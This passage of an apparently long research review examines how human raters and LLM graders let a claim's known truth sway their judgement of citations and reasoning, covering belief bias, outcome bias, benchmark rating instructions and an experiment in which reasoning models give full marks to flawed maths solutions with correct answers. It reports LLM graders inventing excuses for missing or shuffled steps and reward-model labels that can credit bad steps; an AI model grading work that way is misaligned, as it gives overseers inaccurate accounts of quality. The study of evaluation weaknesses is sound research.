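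Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, again attribute the bias to leniency. Researchers in this dispute agree that people judge an argument more leniently when they believe its conclusion, but disagree about whether belief also makes them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. It seems safest to expect leniency in almost everyone, and careless checking of believable conclusions in some people under some conditions. More able reasoners seem the most likely to be careless in this way, checking carefully when they doubt a conclusion and less carefully when they don't.

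### Research that agrees with the reader

In their 1979 paper *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper used a question that people cared about, whether the death penalty deters murder. They gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it.

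Some participants saw a version of the before-and-after study that found deterrence, and others saw a version that found none. The other study's results varied in the same way, so neither method was always paired with the same result. Participants thought the study that supported their own view was more convincing and better conducted, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation.

After reading evidence on both sides, the two groups also reported that their views had become more extreme. Later researchers have often failed to find this polarisation, even when people's ratings of the arguments clearly depended on their beliefs. The effect of beliefs on ratings is more relevant to assessing raters than the change in views.

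Scientists also showed biased assimilation in Koehler's second study, in which parapsychologists and sceptics judged research on extrasensory perception. The first study, with graduate students, showed that the effect of a result agreeing with the reader's belief grew with the strength of that belief. Koehler also found that the effect was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

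People who already hold different beliefs may differ in other ways, such as what they have read. *The Theory-Ladenness of Data* describes an experiment that avoids this problem by creating the beliefs. One group read evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded, the other read evidence that they were warm-blooded, and each group came to believe what it had read. Both groups then found new data more believable if it fitted their theory. Since the researchers decided who got which theory, the belief itself must have caused the difference.

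This bias doesn't require personal commitment to a belief either. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to guess the result of a study before they read the report. People whose guess was confirmed rated the study's method higher and found its results more important, more interesting and more obvious.

### Can this be rational?

Koehler presented a Bayesian analysis in which scientists could be justified in rating studies higher when they agree with their beliefs, though he also gave reasons against applying it to scientific judgement. In a simple version with invented numbers, half of all studies on a question are sound and get the right answer 90% of the time. The other half are careless and are right half the time. A reader can't tell the two kinds apart by looking, but is 90% sure that the hypothesis being tested is true.

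For this reader, the chance that a sound study will support the hypothesis is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For a careless study it is 0.5. So the probability that a study is sound is

- 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50) = 62% if it supports the hypothesis
- 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) = 26% if it contradicts it.

A reader who is only 70% sure would get 57% and 40%. The gap grows with the strength of the belief, as it did among Koehler's graduate students. If the defence is right, the gap should also shrink when readers judge something they can check for themselves, such as the randomisation, which fits Koehler's other result.

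But the defence only works if the reader has good grounds for the belief. The supporters and opponents of the death penalty could not both have been right about deterrence, and they had probably seen much the same public evidence. If they began with unjustified confidence and used it to dismiss the contrary study, the calculation would be formally correct but still lead them further astray.

The defence doesn't apply to the participants in the syllogism experiments. They had the whole argument in front of them and instructions to take the premises as true, so facts about real cigarettes were irrelevant to whether the conclusion followed.

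A rater with a reliable answer key knows more reliably than any of these readers whether a claim is true. If the rater is completely certain, the two probabilities in the example become 64% and 17%. But a developer who measures correctness separately still doesn't want this guess in the evidence score.

### Identical decisions with different results

Outcome bias is closer to the situation of a rater who learns the answer after seeing the reasoning. Baron and Hershey ran five studies in which students judged medical decisions and gambles. When the outcome was good, the students thought the decision-maker had reasoned better and was more competent, and were more willing to let that person decide for them. In the gambles, they also gave the decision-maker credit when the rejected option would have turned out badly.

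Some of the students were asked whether outcomes ought to count and said no, but their ratings depended on the outcomes anyway. So a person can accept the correct rule and break it without noticing. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, the much larger replication, found that people rated successful decisions as better even when each person saw only one outcome.

Doctors who review other doctors' work do the same. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

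The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The outcome had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 cases.

Some of this is defensible. A case summary leaves out a great deal, and a permanent injury might be a fair clue that the anaesthetist reacted slowly or missed something. Baron and Hershey guarded against such clues by giving full information, which is much harder to do with a real medical case. But reviewers who thought the summary was too thin could have said that the care was impossible to judge. Anyone who used their verdicts to identify bad care would also mistake some bad luck for bad care.

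For *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues wrote a fake manuscript about antibiotics for surgical patients and sent it to more than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. In one version, one treatment worked better than the other, while the second version showed no difference. The versions were otherwise almost identical, with the same methods section word for word.

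About 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the version with no difference. This doesn't prove much about how they judged the evidence, because a reviewer might reasonably think a positive result is more useful to surgeons. Reviewers also scored the methods higher in the positive version (8.2 out of 10, compared with 7.5), which is harder to defend.

The researchers had also planted errors in both versions, and reviewers of the positive version reported about half as many as reviewers of the "no difference" version. That looks like careless reading of a paper whose result they liked, although some reviewers may have noticed errors and not thought them worth mentioning. The experiment shows that people let an attractive result influence how they judge the method. It doesn't directly measure the effect of truth, because a finding of "no difference"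 isn't a false claim.

### Time pressure, expertise and instructions

Evans and Curtis-Holmes reported in 2005 that belief bias increases when people answer quickly. Trippas and colleagues found that time pressure removed the difference in accuracy between believable and unbelievable conclusions. These findings are compatible because hurried people don't have time to check the conclusions they doubt, so they judge both kinds badly and go by belief more often. A researcher who looked only for a difference in d′ might wrongly conclude that time pressure removes belief bias.

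Expertise offers little protection against this bias. The anaesthetists were judging work in their own specialty, and Emerson's reviewers were doing work that journals regularly asked of them. These experiments didn't run the same test on novices, so they can't show whether experts are more or less biased than other people. Experts often hold firmer beliefs, which should make the bias worse, but they also know which details to check.

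Simple instructions to ignore belief don't remove the bias. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues told people to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, and repeated this at the end of the instructions. People still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When Newstead and colleagues gave more detailed instructions, people rejected more of these arguments. This makes sense if part of the problem is that people don't understand what "follows from" means, since a better explanation would then help more than a firmer warning.

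Koehler's result suggests that narrow questions may also help. A reader has less room to bring in a belief when saying whether patients were assigned at random than when grading the whole study.

### What probably carries over to AI raters

The rest is inference, because none of these experiments used AI citations or rationales.

The direction of the effect is probably the same for paid raters. The effect appears with logical arguments, research reports and medical decisions, among students and professionals, and on subjects people care about as well as ones they don't. Some raters may well have no personal interest in the claims, but the students who judged arguments about cigarettes and police dogs had none either, and they still showed the effect.

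The size of the effect is much less certain. Evans and colleagues found an effect of 50 points for belief, but the effect of knowing whether a claim is correct may not be as large. Their participants had no experience with syllogisms and judged no more than eight arguments each, whereas raters may judge hundreds of citations, and some get training and feedback. Checking whether a page contains a stated fact is also often easier than checking a syllogism, so raters have less need to rely on belief. The bias should be larger where support is a matter of degree, as when a rater must decide whether one small trial is enough evidence for a medical claim.

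On the other hand, the students only found the conclusions more or less believable, whereas a rater with an answer key knows, or thinks they know, that a claim is false. If the effect grows with the strength of belief, as it did in Koehler's first study, informed raters could be more biased than people with only a hunch. Raters whose pay depends on speed would have another reason to rely on what they know about the claim and skip the source.

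Comparing two answers side by side may not help as much as the forced-choice experiments suggest. In those experiments, leniency cancels out when both conclusions are equally believable. But raters of AI systems often compare two answers to the same question, and one may be true and the other false. A rater who favours the evidence for true claims will then choose the true answer. The comparison removes the bias only if both claims are true or both are false, and the rater can see both sources in full.

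Identifying biased raters and dismissing them looks difficult, because in the third experiment a student who judged one argument by its logic was about as likely as any other student to judge the next by its conclusion. A short screening test could easily pass a person who will later be biased and fail one who is no worse than the rest. Checking individual ratings might be more useful. If a rater's written reason for accepting a citation mentions nothing in the source, the score may well depend on what the rater believed about the claim.

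## What rating instructions say, and data in which support and truth were both rated

A rater who rejects good evidence for a false claim may be biased, or may be following the instructions. Researchers have given raters quite different rules about using their own knowledge, so anyone who finds a correctness effect in a set of ratings has to check the instructions before attributing it to bias.

### Understanding the answer before seeing the source

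Rashkin and colleagues' procedure, Attributable to Identified Sources, has two stages. In the first, the rater sees the system's answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and says whether all of the information is understandable. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first album came out, "he was 25 years old" passes, because the conversation makes clear who "he" is. "It is the best team in the NBA" fails as an answer to how many championships Michael Jordan won, because it's unclear what "it" refers to. Raters don't score the support for an answer that fails.

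In the second stage, the rater sees the source and says whether it supports everything in the answer. One unsupported detail is enough for a "no". In one of the examples that raters study, the answer says that the New York subway opened in late 1904, and the document gives only the year. The correct rating is "not fully attributable", even though the subway did open in October 1904. Raters learn from this example to reject a true claim if the source doesn't contain it. The instructions for rating conversations have no matching example of a false answer that the source supports.

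Rashkin and colleagues have raters read the answer before they see the source, because raters who can already see the source tend to use it to work out what a vague answer must have meant. This two-stage design was meant to deal with vagueness, and it doesn't stop raters from using what they know about the claim. It may even encourage this, since raters have time to decide whether they believe the claim before they see the evidence.

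The instructions tell raters to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy and whether the answer is relevant to the question, but they don't mention raters who already know whether the answer is true. The "according to" test gives some protection, since a rater who knows when the subway opened can still see that it's wrong to say "according to this document, it opened in late 1904" if the document doesn't say so. Raters also skip any source that they would need expert knowledge to understand, such as a table of the chemical reactions in the Krebs cycle. This removes many cases in which a rater can't interpret the evidence and would be most tempted to judge by whether the answer is true.

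In practice, the raters rejected some true details. A human-written answer correctly said that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The passage, about Liverpool Football Club, named the musical but not the year, and raters marked the answer as unsupported.

Raters' outside knowledge did affect other ratings, though. One answer described a charity founded by the musician John Mayer, but its source's sentence about the charity called the founder only "mayer". Raters accepted the answer, but two of the researchers, acting as experts, did not. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that people who know of the musician may find it easier to tell that this is the same Mayer. In a similar case, three of five raters rejected an answer about Ann Veneman, a former US agriculture secretary, because the source gave only her surname. Rashkin and colleagues think that raters inevitably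 use world knowledge when drawing inferences, and that this makes ratings noisy.

### A rule against known falsehoods

For GopherCite, DeepMind's quoting system, Menick and colleagues instead told raters that the evidence must be enough to convince them that the whole answer is true. Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false or needed more information to be convinced. The full instructions also told them to use only information from the rating app, not to search the web, and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. The app showed the page's title and the quotation but not the web address, to encourage raters to judge the quotation by itself.

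These rules can conflict. Suppose GopherCite quotes a Wikipedia article that contains a mistake, and the rater notices. The rule about known falsehoods requires the rater to reject the answer, but the rule about Wikipedia requires the rater to accept it. The rule about using only the app also requires the rater to accept it, because the rater's knowledge came from outside the app. The instructions don't say which rule takes priority.

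The instructions also treat true and false claims differently. A rater who knows that a claim is false has a simple rule to follow, but one who knows that it is true has to decide whether the quotation is "sufficient to convince" someone who is already convinced. The only sensible way to do this is to imagine not knowing the answer, which the instructions don't suggest. The people in Fischhoff's experiment who knew how a story ended were bad at imagining that they didn't.

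This may not matter when the quotation states the answer directly. In the example at the top of the instructions, the answer is that the Earth tilts at 23.4 degrees, and the quotation gives that figure. It could matter more when the quotation leaves a small gap that the rater can fill without noticing.

In one such case, GopherCite was asked for a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team. It answered Castleford, which was correct, but quoted a sentence that mentioned the team and not the county or the river. The raters correctly marked the answer as unsupported, although DeepMind had recruited them in Britain and some may well have known where Castleford is.

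The rule about known falsehoods can produce a correctness effect without any bias. Take a rater who accepts good evidence 80% of the time and poor evidence 35% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. Now suppose that this rater recognises 30% of false claims as false, and rejects them as instructed. For false claims, the acceptance rates fall to 0.7 × 80 = 56% and 0.7 × 35 = 24.5%. The correctness effect is

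[(80 − 56) + (35 − 24.5)] / 2 = 17 points.

All 17 points come from raters following the instructions. A researcher who used GopherCite's wording in a crossed experiment would therefore overestimate the bias, unless they changed the rule or measured its effect separately. The rule makes sense if developers want a single score for whether users can trust an answer. But a reward model trained on that score can't separate low marks given for a poor quotation from low marks given because the rater knew the claim was false.

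### Newer instructions

Several recent benchmarks explicitly tell raters to set their own knowledge aside. *VetScore* (2026) evaluates long AI answers to veterinary questions, and its raters decide whether the cited excerpts support each claim. The guidelines tell raters not to judge whether the claim is correct in general. They should answer "no" for a true claim that the excerpts don't support, and "yes" for a supported claim even if they suspect that the source is wrong.

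In *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), the raters, who are research assistants, must also use only the cited passage and ignore whether a claim might be true according to outside knowledge. They see the passage with two versions of a claim, one that the passage justifies and one that goes further than the passage allows. Comparing two claims with the same passage is a good way to focus raters on the evidence, but it doesn't separate evidence quality from truth, because a stronger claim is also more likely to be false. The raters also see suggested labels, which they can correct, so they have a belief about the right answer before they have judged the passage.

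The most detailed rule is in the LLM grader's prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), which compares AI-written research reports. The grader gives each claim two verdicts. The citation verdict may use only the sources the report originally cited, while the fact verdict may use all the evidence collected. The prompt tells the grader not to improve the citation verdict because of additional sources, and not to fill in missing premises. These instructions address the problem well, but they may not be enough, because the grader gives both verdicts in one reply and sees the additional evidence when it judges the original citation.

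Other benchmarks focus on defining support strictly. *DEER* (2025) counts a claim as supported only if the cited document clearly and directly includes the claim's core facts. *MedCite* (2025) requires the source to address all of the claim's key terms and concepts explicitly. Its raters can use only the abstract of a medical paper, so a doctor who remembers the relevant result from the full paper has to reject the citation if the abstract doesn't mention it. These strict definitions should reduce the influence of raters' beliefs about whether a claim is true, because raters who have to find each fact in the text have less need to rely on an overall impression.

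The instructions disagree most about false claims and about how much raters may add from their own knowledge:

| Instructions | True claim, source doesn't support it | False claim, source supports it | Adding missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Reject | Accept | No assumptions beyond the text |
| Menick and colleagues | Reject | Reject if known to be false | Not allowed |
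| Malaviya and colleagues | Reject | Accept | Common-sense facts allowed |
| *VetScore* | Reject | Accept | Reasonable inferences allowed |
| *CompareDR*, citation verdict | Reject | Accept | No missing premises |

Researchers often check their instructions by measuring how well raters agree. For *DEER*, two people with a master's degree or equivalent experience rated the same 100 claims. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that they understood the task in the same way, but not that they were unbiased. Two raters who ignored the sources and accepted every claim they knew to be true would have a kappa of 1 if they knew the same things.

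Comparisons between people and LLM graders have the same weakness. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers marked a claim as fully supported only if the cited sources supported every aspect of it. An LLM grader agreed with them 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the grader accepted a claim that the researchers had rejected. Agreement rose to 75% when the comparison left out one system whose claims were hard to interpret, so unclear claims caused some of the disagreement. The truth of the claims might also have influenced the grader. Testing this would require checking whether the claims it wrongly accepted were true more often than the ones it correctly rejected.

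A rater who sees a support score called "factuality" could easily think the task is to judge whether the claim is true. *DEER* describes its raters as assessing "factuality", although they judged only whether the source supported the claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) also uses the word as the heading for an LLM grader's scores of how well sources support claims.

### Rating reasons instead of sources

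Instructions for rating rationales are harder to write. A rater has to see an answer to judge the reasons for it, so studies of free-text rationales usually show both and ask whether the rationale justifies the answer. If the question is easy, the rater can also tell immediately whether the answer is right.

The word "justifies" causes some of the difficulty. If a system says that 7 × 8 is 54, many people would say that nothing could justify that answer, however sensible the explanation looks. A rater who thinks this way understands the question but gives every false answer a low score. It might be better to ask how much the explanation would raise the confidence of someone who didn't already know the answer. This is close to asking for Baccini and Hartmann's likelihood ratio, although raters who know the answer would still have to imagine not knowing it.

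Instructions for rating rationales also can't just tell raters to ignore what they know and use only the text. Unlike a citation, which can support a claim even if the source is wrong, a rationale is poor if its premises are false, so raters need some knowledge of the world to judge it. In the Berlin example, they should check whether the German parliament sits in Berlin and whether capitals always contain the parliament, while ignoring their knowledge that Berlin is the capital.

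One way to reduce the problem is to use claims that have no answer key. In *STATEFUL DISCOVERY*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) tested AI agents that explore a dataset and report whatever they find. They took the datasets from existing benchmarks but removed the questions and target answers. An LLM grader scored each claim from 1 to 5 for "evidential support", meaning how well the output of the agent's analysis supports the claim. The grader saw only the claim, the evidence and a description of the data. A separate prompt, which didn't include the evidence, was used to judge how much the claim added to a simple first analysis.

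In their example, an agent analyses how people with dyslexia read. The data directly support the claim that these people read more slowly. The agent might also claim that a non-native language background makes the difficulty worse, but the data don't adequately support this without evidence that the groups had comparable tasks. The second claim could easily be true and should still get a low score for support. Even without an answer key, an LLM grader may believe the claim because it learned from its training data that such claims are plausible.

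Separate scores let researchers see when a system is good at only one thing. On one group of tasks, a simple coding agent averaged 4.27 for evidential support but 2.51 for how much its claims added. It mostly reported safe findings. The grader clearly distinguished between the two scores, although the second measures how useful a claim is, not whether it's true.

### GopherCite's answers to misleading questions

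A few datasets contain separate ratings of support and truth for the same answers. The gap is most striking in GopherCite's TruthfulQA results, where raters judged 59.3% of answers supported and plausible but 22.4% truthful. Menick and colleagues gave the raters who judged truth an answer key but hid the quotations from them.

Of the answers, 59.3% were rated as supported and plausible, and 22.4% were rated as truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also rated as supported and plausible, at least 36.9% of the answers (59.3 − 22.4) were rated as supported and plausible but not truthful. This is strong evidence that the two scores measure different things.

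The published totals show very little about bias because they don't show how the ratings overlap. If raters accepted the evidence for all of the truthful answers, they accepted it for 36.9 / 77.6 = 48% of the others, a gap of 52 points in favour of the truthful answers. If they accepted it for none of the truthful answers, they accepted it for 59.3 / 77.6 = 76% of the others, a gap of 76 points in the other direction. The totals are consistent with both extremes and anything in between.

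Researchers who had the ratings for each answer could calculate the actual gap, but it still wouldn't measure bias, because with questions like TruthfulQA's, a page that repeats a misconception is often easier to find than one that denies it. Menick and colleagues point out that if no page says that Red Bull can't make you grow wings, GopherCite has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. But many people have written about the myth that we use only 10% of our brains. When asked about this, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and quoted a supporting article.

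False answers in this dataset may therefore have better evidence than true ones, which could hide a bias. Take the lenient rater from the earlier example, who has a correctness effect of 25 points. Suppose that 80% of the false answers and 20% of the true ones have good evidence. The rater accepts

- 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60% of the evidence for false answers
- 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58% of the evidence for true answers.

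The bias is large, but the ratings show almost no difference.

On TruthfulQA, an answer counts as truthful if it says nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. Gopher, the model underlying GopherCite, scored higher for truthfulness without citations (31.0%) than GopherCite did, but its answers were less often informative. The share of answers that raters judged both truthful and informative was almost the same for the two models, at 21.2% and 22.2%.

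The raters who accepted the Red Bull and *Fahrenheit 451* answers as supported left comments suggesting that they could see the claims weren't true. Under the rule about known falsehoods, they should have marked both as unsupported. So knowing that a claim is false doesn't always lower the score, even when the instructions require it.

These may be unusually easy cases, because people readily recognise a slogan or the plot of a novel. Menick and colleagues note that the raters' training hadn't covered such cases, so the raters had to decide for themselves what "supported" meant. Raters may be much less willing to accept that a convincing quotation supports a false medical claim.

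It's also risky to infer bias from a single rejection. Asked what the lines on your palm mean, GopherCite answered that you are a heartless pig, and quoted a joke article. Raters marked the answer as unsupported. They may have rejected it because it's absurd, but the article's description applied only to people with a short or missing heart line, and GopherCite's answer left out that condition, so an unbiased rater could have rejected it too.

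### Specialists who rated both

*EXPERTQA* comes closer to what a study of bias needs, because the same specialist rated both the support for each claim and its correctness. Malaviya and colleagues told the specialists to judge support without considering whether the claim was correct, even if the evidence came from an unreliable source. The specialists could take some common-sense facts for granted. They then rated the claim's relevance and correctness. To judge correctness, they could use their own expertise, a quick web search and the evidence the system provided.

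This last permission makes the ratings hard to interpret. A specialist who is unsure about a claim may read a convincing source and then mark the claim as "probably correct". Supported claims will then get higher correctness scores because the evidence reasonably changed the specialist's mind. A correlation between the two scores therefore wouldn't show whether truth had affected the support score or support had affected the correctness score. GopherCite's truth ratings don't have this problem, because those raters never saw the quotations.

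The specialists did distinguish between whether a claim was correct and whether it was supported. In many fields, they rated more than 85% of claims as correct, but around 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law lacked complete support. If more than 85% of the medical claims were rated correct, at least 20% were correct but not fully supported.

The specialists also relied on knowledge that wasn't in the sources. Malaviya and colleagues compared the specialists' ratings with those of an automatic checker, a language model trained to detect whether one text implies another. The specialists agreed with 88% of the checker's "supported" ratings, but the checker gave that rating to only 38% of the claims that the specialists considered supported. This was partly because the checker required every detail to be in the source, while the specialists filled in gaps.

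One example claim was that baking soda or calcium carbonate raises the pH of swimming-pool water. The source said that alkalis raise the pH, and mentioned baking soda but not calcium carbonate. The specialist knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali and marked the claim as completely supported.

Filling gaps in this way tends to favour true claims. Suppose the system had cited the same source for the claim that table salt raises the pH. A specialist knows that table salt isn't an alkali, so has no fact to add and rejects the claim. A rater who knew no chemistry might reject both claims, because the source mentions neither substance, but the specialist's knowledge helps only the true one. This can happen even if the specialist reads carefully and applies the same standard to both. Whether it counts as an error depends on the instructions, and many people wouldn't call the chemistry of calcium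 carbonate common sense.

The checker's results also differed between types of system. Some systems searched Google and wrote an answer from the results, while others had GPT-4 write the answer from memory and then searched for sources. For claims that needed a citation and that specialists considered completely supported, the checker's average score was 0.78 out of 1 for the first type and 0.24 for the second. Perhaps specialists recognised GPT-4's claims as true and so didn't insist that the source contain every detail. But systems that write from a source also tend to copy its wording, which makes the checker's job easier, and the data can't separate these two explanations.

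A checker trained on such ratings will learn the specialists' habits. After Malaviya and colleagues trained their checker on part of the dataset, it recognised 95% of the supported claims from the Google version of the second type of system, up from 17%. Specialists agreed with 77% of its acceptances, down from 87%. The trained checker is better at predicting what specialists will say, which is different from judging the source by itself.

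Since the dataset is public, a researcher could compare how often specialists accepted the evidence for claims they considered correct and for those they considered incorrect. The rate would almost certainly be higher for the claims they considered correct. But the difference would combine any bias with the evidence's effect on the specialists' beliefs, the tendency of true claims to have better sources, and the halo effect that can arise when one person gives several scores in a row.

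The correctness ratings are also likely to contain mistakes. Specialists spent an average of 13.8 minutes on an answer with about 5.8 claims, or 2.4 minutes per claim, and in that time they had to give all of the ratings and rewrite the claim where necessary. Huang and colleagues found only 60.8% accuracy even under more favourable conditions. Each of their specialists had published research in the relevant field, chose the three reports they felt most confident about, and knew that they had to pass hidden tests to be paid in full.

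Mistakes like these may matter less for a study of bias than they seem to. If raters score evidence by what they believe, a specialist's opinion of a claim predicts the support score better than the claim's truth does. *EXPERTQA* records that opinion, while the TruthfulQA ratings don't record what the people judging support believed. But the specialists gave their opinions after reading the evidence, so the researchers don't know what they believed beforehand. Having the specialists rate each claim's correctness before opening the source would fix this, though the researchers would still need an independent measure of how good the evidence was.

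## Experiments with correct answers and faulty reasoning

Researchers can measure evidence quality without relying on raters by deliberately damaging good evidence. This is fairly easy in mathematics, where they can spoil the reasoning in a correct worked solution without changing the answer. The answer is then the claim, and the working is the rationale. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, made 1,001 such solutions and had people and language models grade them.

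### Four kinds of flaw

The problems came from school and competition mathematics. Sun and colleagues spoiled the solutions in four ways:

- They deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on information the question no longer gave.
- They put the steps in a random order.
- They removed a step that the argument needed.
- They had a language model rewrite the solution as circular reasoning, which asserts the answer in academic language without deriving it.

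The experiment also included two control sets of 861 solutions each. One contained sound solutions with correct answers. For the other, a language model wrote solutions that each had a plausible mistake and a wrong answer.

Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (entirely correct, with no flaw in the reasoning). The instructions included six marked examples. In these, shuffled steps earned a 1 and an invented premise earned a 0, so graders had reason to treat both as serious errors. Sun and colleagues counted a 3 as accepting the solution and any lower mark as rejecting it.

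One circular solution answers a problem about Jeff, who has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many matchbox cars as trucks. The problem asks how many trucks he has, and the solution correctly answers 20. It appeals to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and argues that the number must be 20 because 20, when doubled to give the cars, completes the set of 60. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave this solution a 3. The model credited it with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, which the solution never states, and treated the invented principle as a matter of style.

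Full marks were too generous, but the example is less clear-cut than it looks. Twenty trucks and forty cars do make sixty vehicles, and the solution more or less includes this sum, so a lenient reader could treat it as a guess followed by a check. Readers could also disagree about missing steps, because mathematicians often skip steps.

### How people graded the solutions

Sun and colleagues recruited 195 adults in the United States through an online platform. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three of each type, and never saw the same problem twice. All the problems were at primary-school level. Participants earned $10 plus 10 cents for every item they got right.

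They solved 80.8% of the problems. As graders, they correctly accepted 83.1% of the sound solutions. They wrongly accepted 25.5% of the badly reasoned solutions with right answers and 19.7% of those with wrong answers.

The gap is 5.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 points if we treat the 585 grades of each type as independent. The students in Evans and colleagues' experiments accepted invalid arguments 53 to 84 points more often when the conclusion was believable. Nobody told Sun's graders the right answers, but most could have worked them out.

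### Why 5.8 points isn't a clean correctness effect

The flaws differed between the two sets. Most of the solutions with wrong answers probably contained an outright mistake, such as bad arithmetic or the wrong formula. But a solution with shuffled steps or a missing step may contain no false statement. Graders might find false statements easier to notice, whether or not the final answer is correct.

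People were close to chance at spotting missing steps, and this may explain the whole gap. Suppose that each kind of flaw made up a quarter of the items, and that people passed half of the solutions with a missing step. Then they passed

(4 × 25.5 − 50) / 3 = 17%

of the others, which is slightly less than the 19.7% for solutions with wrong answers. Someone who passes a solution with a missing step may simply have filled the gap without noticing, like the specialist who knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali. On the other hand, a small gap could hide a larger effect if the mistakes in the wrong-answer solutions were harder to spot than the other flaws.

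The experiment also included no cases of sound reasoning with a wrong answer, so it measured only one of the two gaps whose average is the correctness effect. If people had accepted such cases 80% of the time, the correctness effect would be (3.1 + 5.8) / 2 = 4.5 points. If they had accepted them 20% of the time, it would be (63.1 + 5.8) / 2 = 34.5 points.

It's hard to pair sound reasoning with a wrong answer in mathematics, because reasoning soundly from the facts in the question leads to the right answer. It's easier with citations, since a source can be wrong.

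### Language models as graders

Sun and colleagues gave the same task to nine language models trained to reason at length before answering. Each solved at least 94.7% of the problems and accepted at least 90.5% of the sound solutions. The models almost always detected bad reasoning when the answer was wrong. When the answer was right, o1 detected bad reasoning in 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 in 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, in 83.4%.

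These are the rates at which people and models accepted bad reasoning:

| Grader | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25.5% | 19.7% | 5.8 |
| o1 | 74.8% | at most 2.6% | at least 72 |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% | at most 2.6% | at least 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 0.1% | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% | at most 2.6% | at least 14 |

Claude Fable 5 accepted bad reasoning less often than people did, both when the answer was right and when it was wrong, but its verdicts depended more on the answer. It accepted bad reasoning at least six times as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong, while people did so 1.3 times as often. The comparison isn't exact, because people graded a small, easy subset, while the models also graded competition problems, on which the models did worse.

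Gemini 3 Flash had written all the solutions with wrong answers, so the graders might have recognised its style. Sun and colleagues checked this with 240 new wrong solutions that imitated the style of the originals. Five of the models still detected 88.8% to 99.6% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11% of them, up from 2.6%, so style may have helped it a little.

The models caught most of the circular reasoning, but many overlooked shuffled steps, and all did badly on missing steps. In one solution with a missing step, Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40 and then, without mentioning the 15 miles, concludes that he rode 25 miles between the stops. DeepSeek R1 noted the omission but concluded that the student must have used the number "internally", and gave the solution a 3.

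### Solving first or tracing the steps

A grader can solve the problem first and compare the results, which Sun and colleagues call independent solving, or go through the solution line by line, which they call step tracing. They expected models to favour independent solving because developers train them mainly to produce right answers. A grader who solves the problem first and checks only the final answer will miss every flaw in a solution whose answer is right.

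Another language model sorted the graders' written reasoning, or a summary of it, into these two categories. It also recorded how each grader handled the flaw. Some missed it completely, and others noticed something odd but invented an excuse for it, which Sun and colleagues call forced rationalization.

GPT-5.4 graded a shuffled solution to a problem about someone watching a 52-hour television show. The solution adds 22 and 11 before explaining where either number comes from. GPT-5.4 recalculated every value, found that they all matched, and gave full marks, remarking only that the order was "not ideal".

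When models graded faulty reasoning that reached the correct answer, they often solved the problem themselves first. They also often made excuses for the flaws, but rarely did so when the answer was wrong. This suggests that the correct answer encouraged the excuses, although the flaws in the solutions with wrong answers were also harder to excuse.

The sorting can't show that solving first causes graders to miss flaws, because the instructions defined solving first to include glossing over the student's steps after solving the problem and matching the answer. The sorting also agreed with human labels on only about three-quarters of 100 examples. Graders that trace the steps can also miss flaws. GPT-6 Astra traced Jeff's toy-car solution and DeepSeek R1 traced Henry's bike ride, and both gave full marks.

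### Models that score each step

Process reward models are designed to score every step of a solution, and developers can use these scores to reward good reasoning during training. Sun and colleagues tested one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5. The model accepted 79.3% of the sound solutions. When the reasoning was faulty, it accepted 32.2% of solutions with a correct answer and 6.2% of those with a wrong one. It caught 91% of circular arguments but only 49% of missing steps.

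This model scores each step from the text up to that point, so the final answer can't affect its scores for the early steps. When the answer was wrong, the lowest score so far had, on average, fallen below 0.5 before the middle of the solution. In many cases, then, the mistakes themselves probably lowered the scores, which supports the suspicion that the flaws in the wrong-answer set were easier to see. Some of the gap for people and other models may have the same cause.

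Correctness can also affect a process reward model through its training. Labelling every step by hand is expensive, so developers often have a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer. If eight out of ten attempts succeed, the step is labelled 0.8. A strong model can often reach the right answer despite missing or jumbled earlier steps, so a bad step may get a high label. Sun and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but haven't tested it. If they are right, correctness can distort the scores for reasoning even when no rater saw the answer.

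### Replacing the answer inside the model

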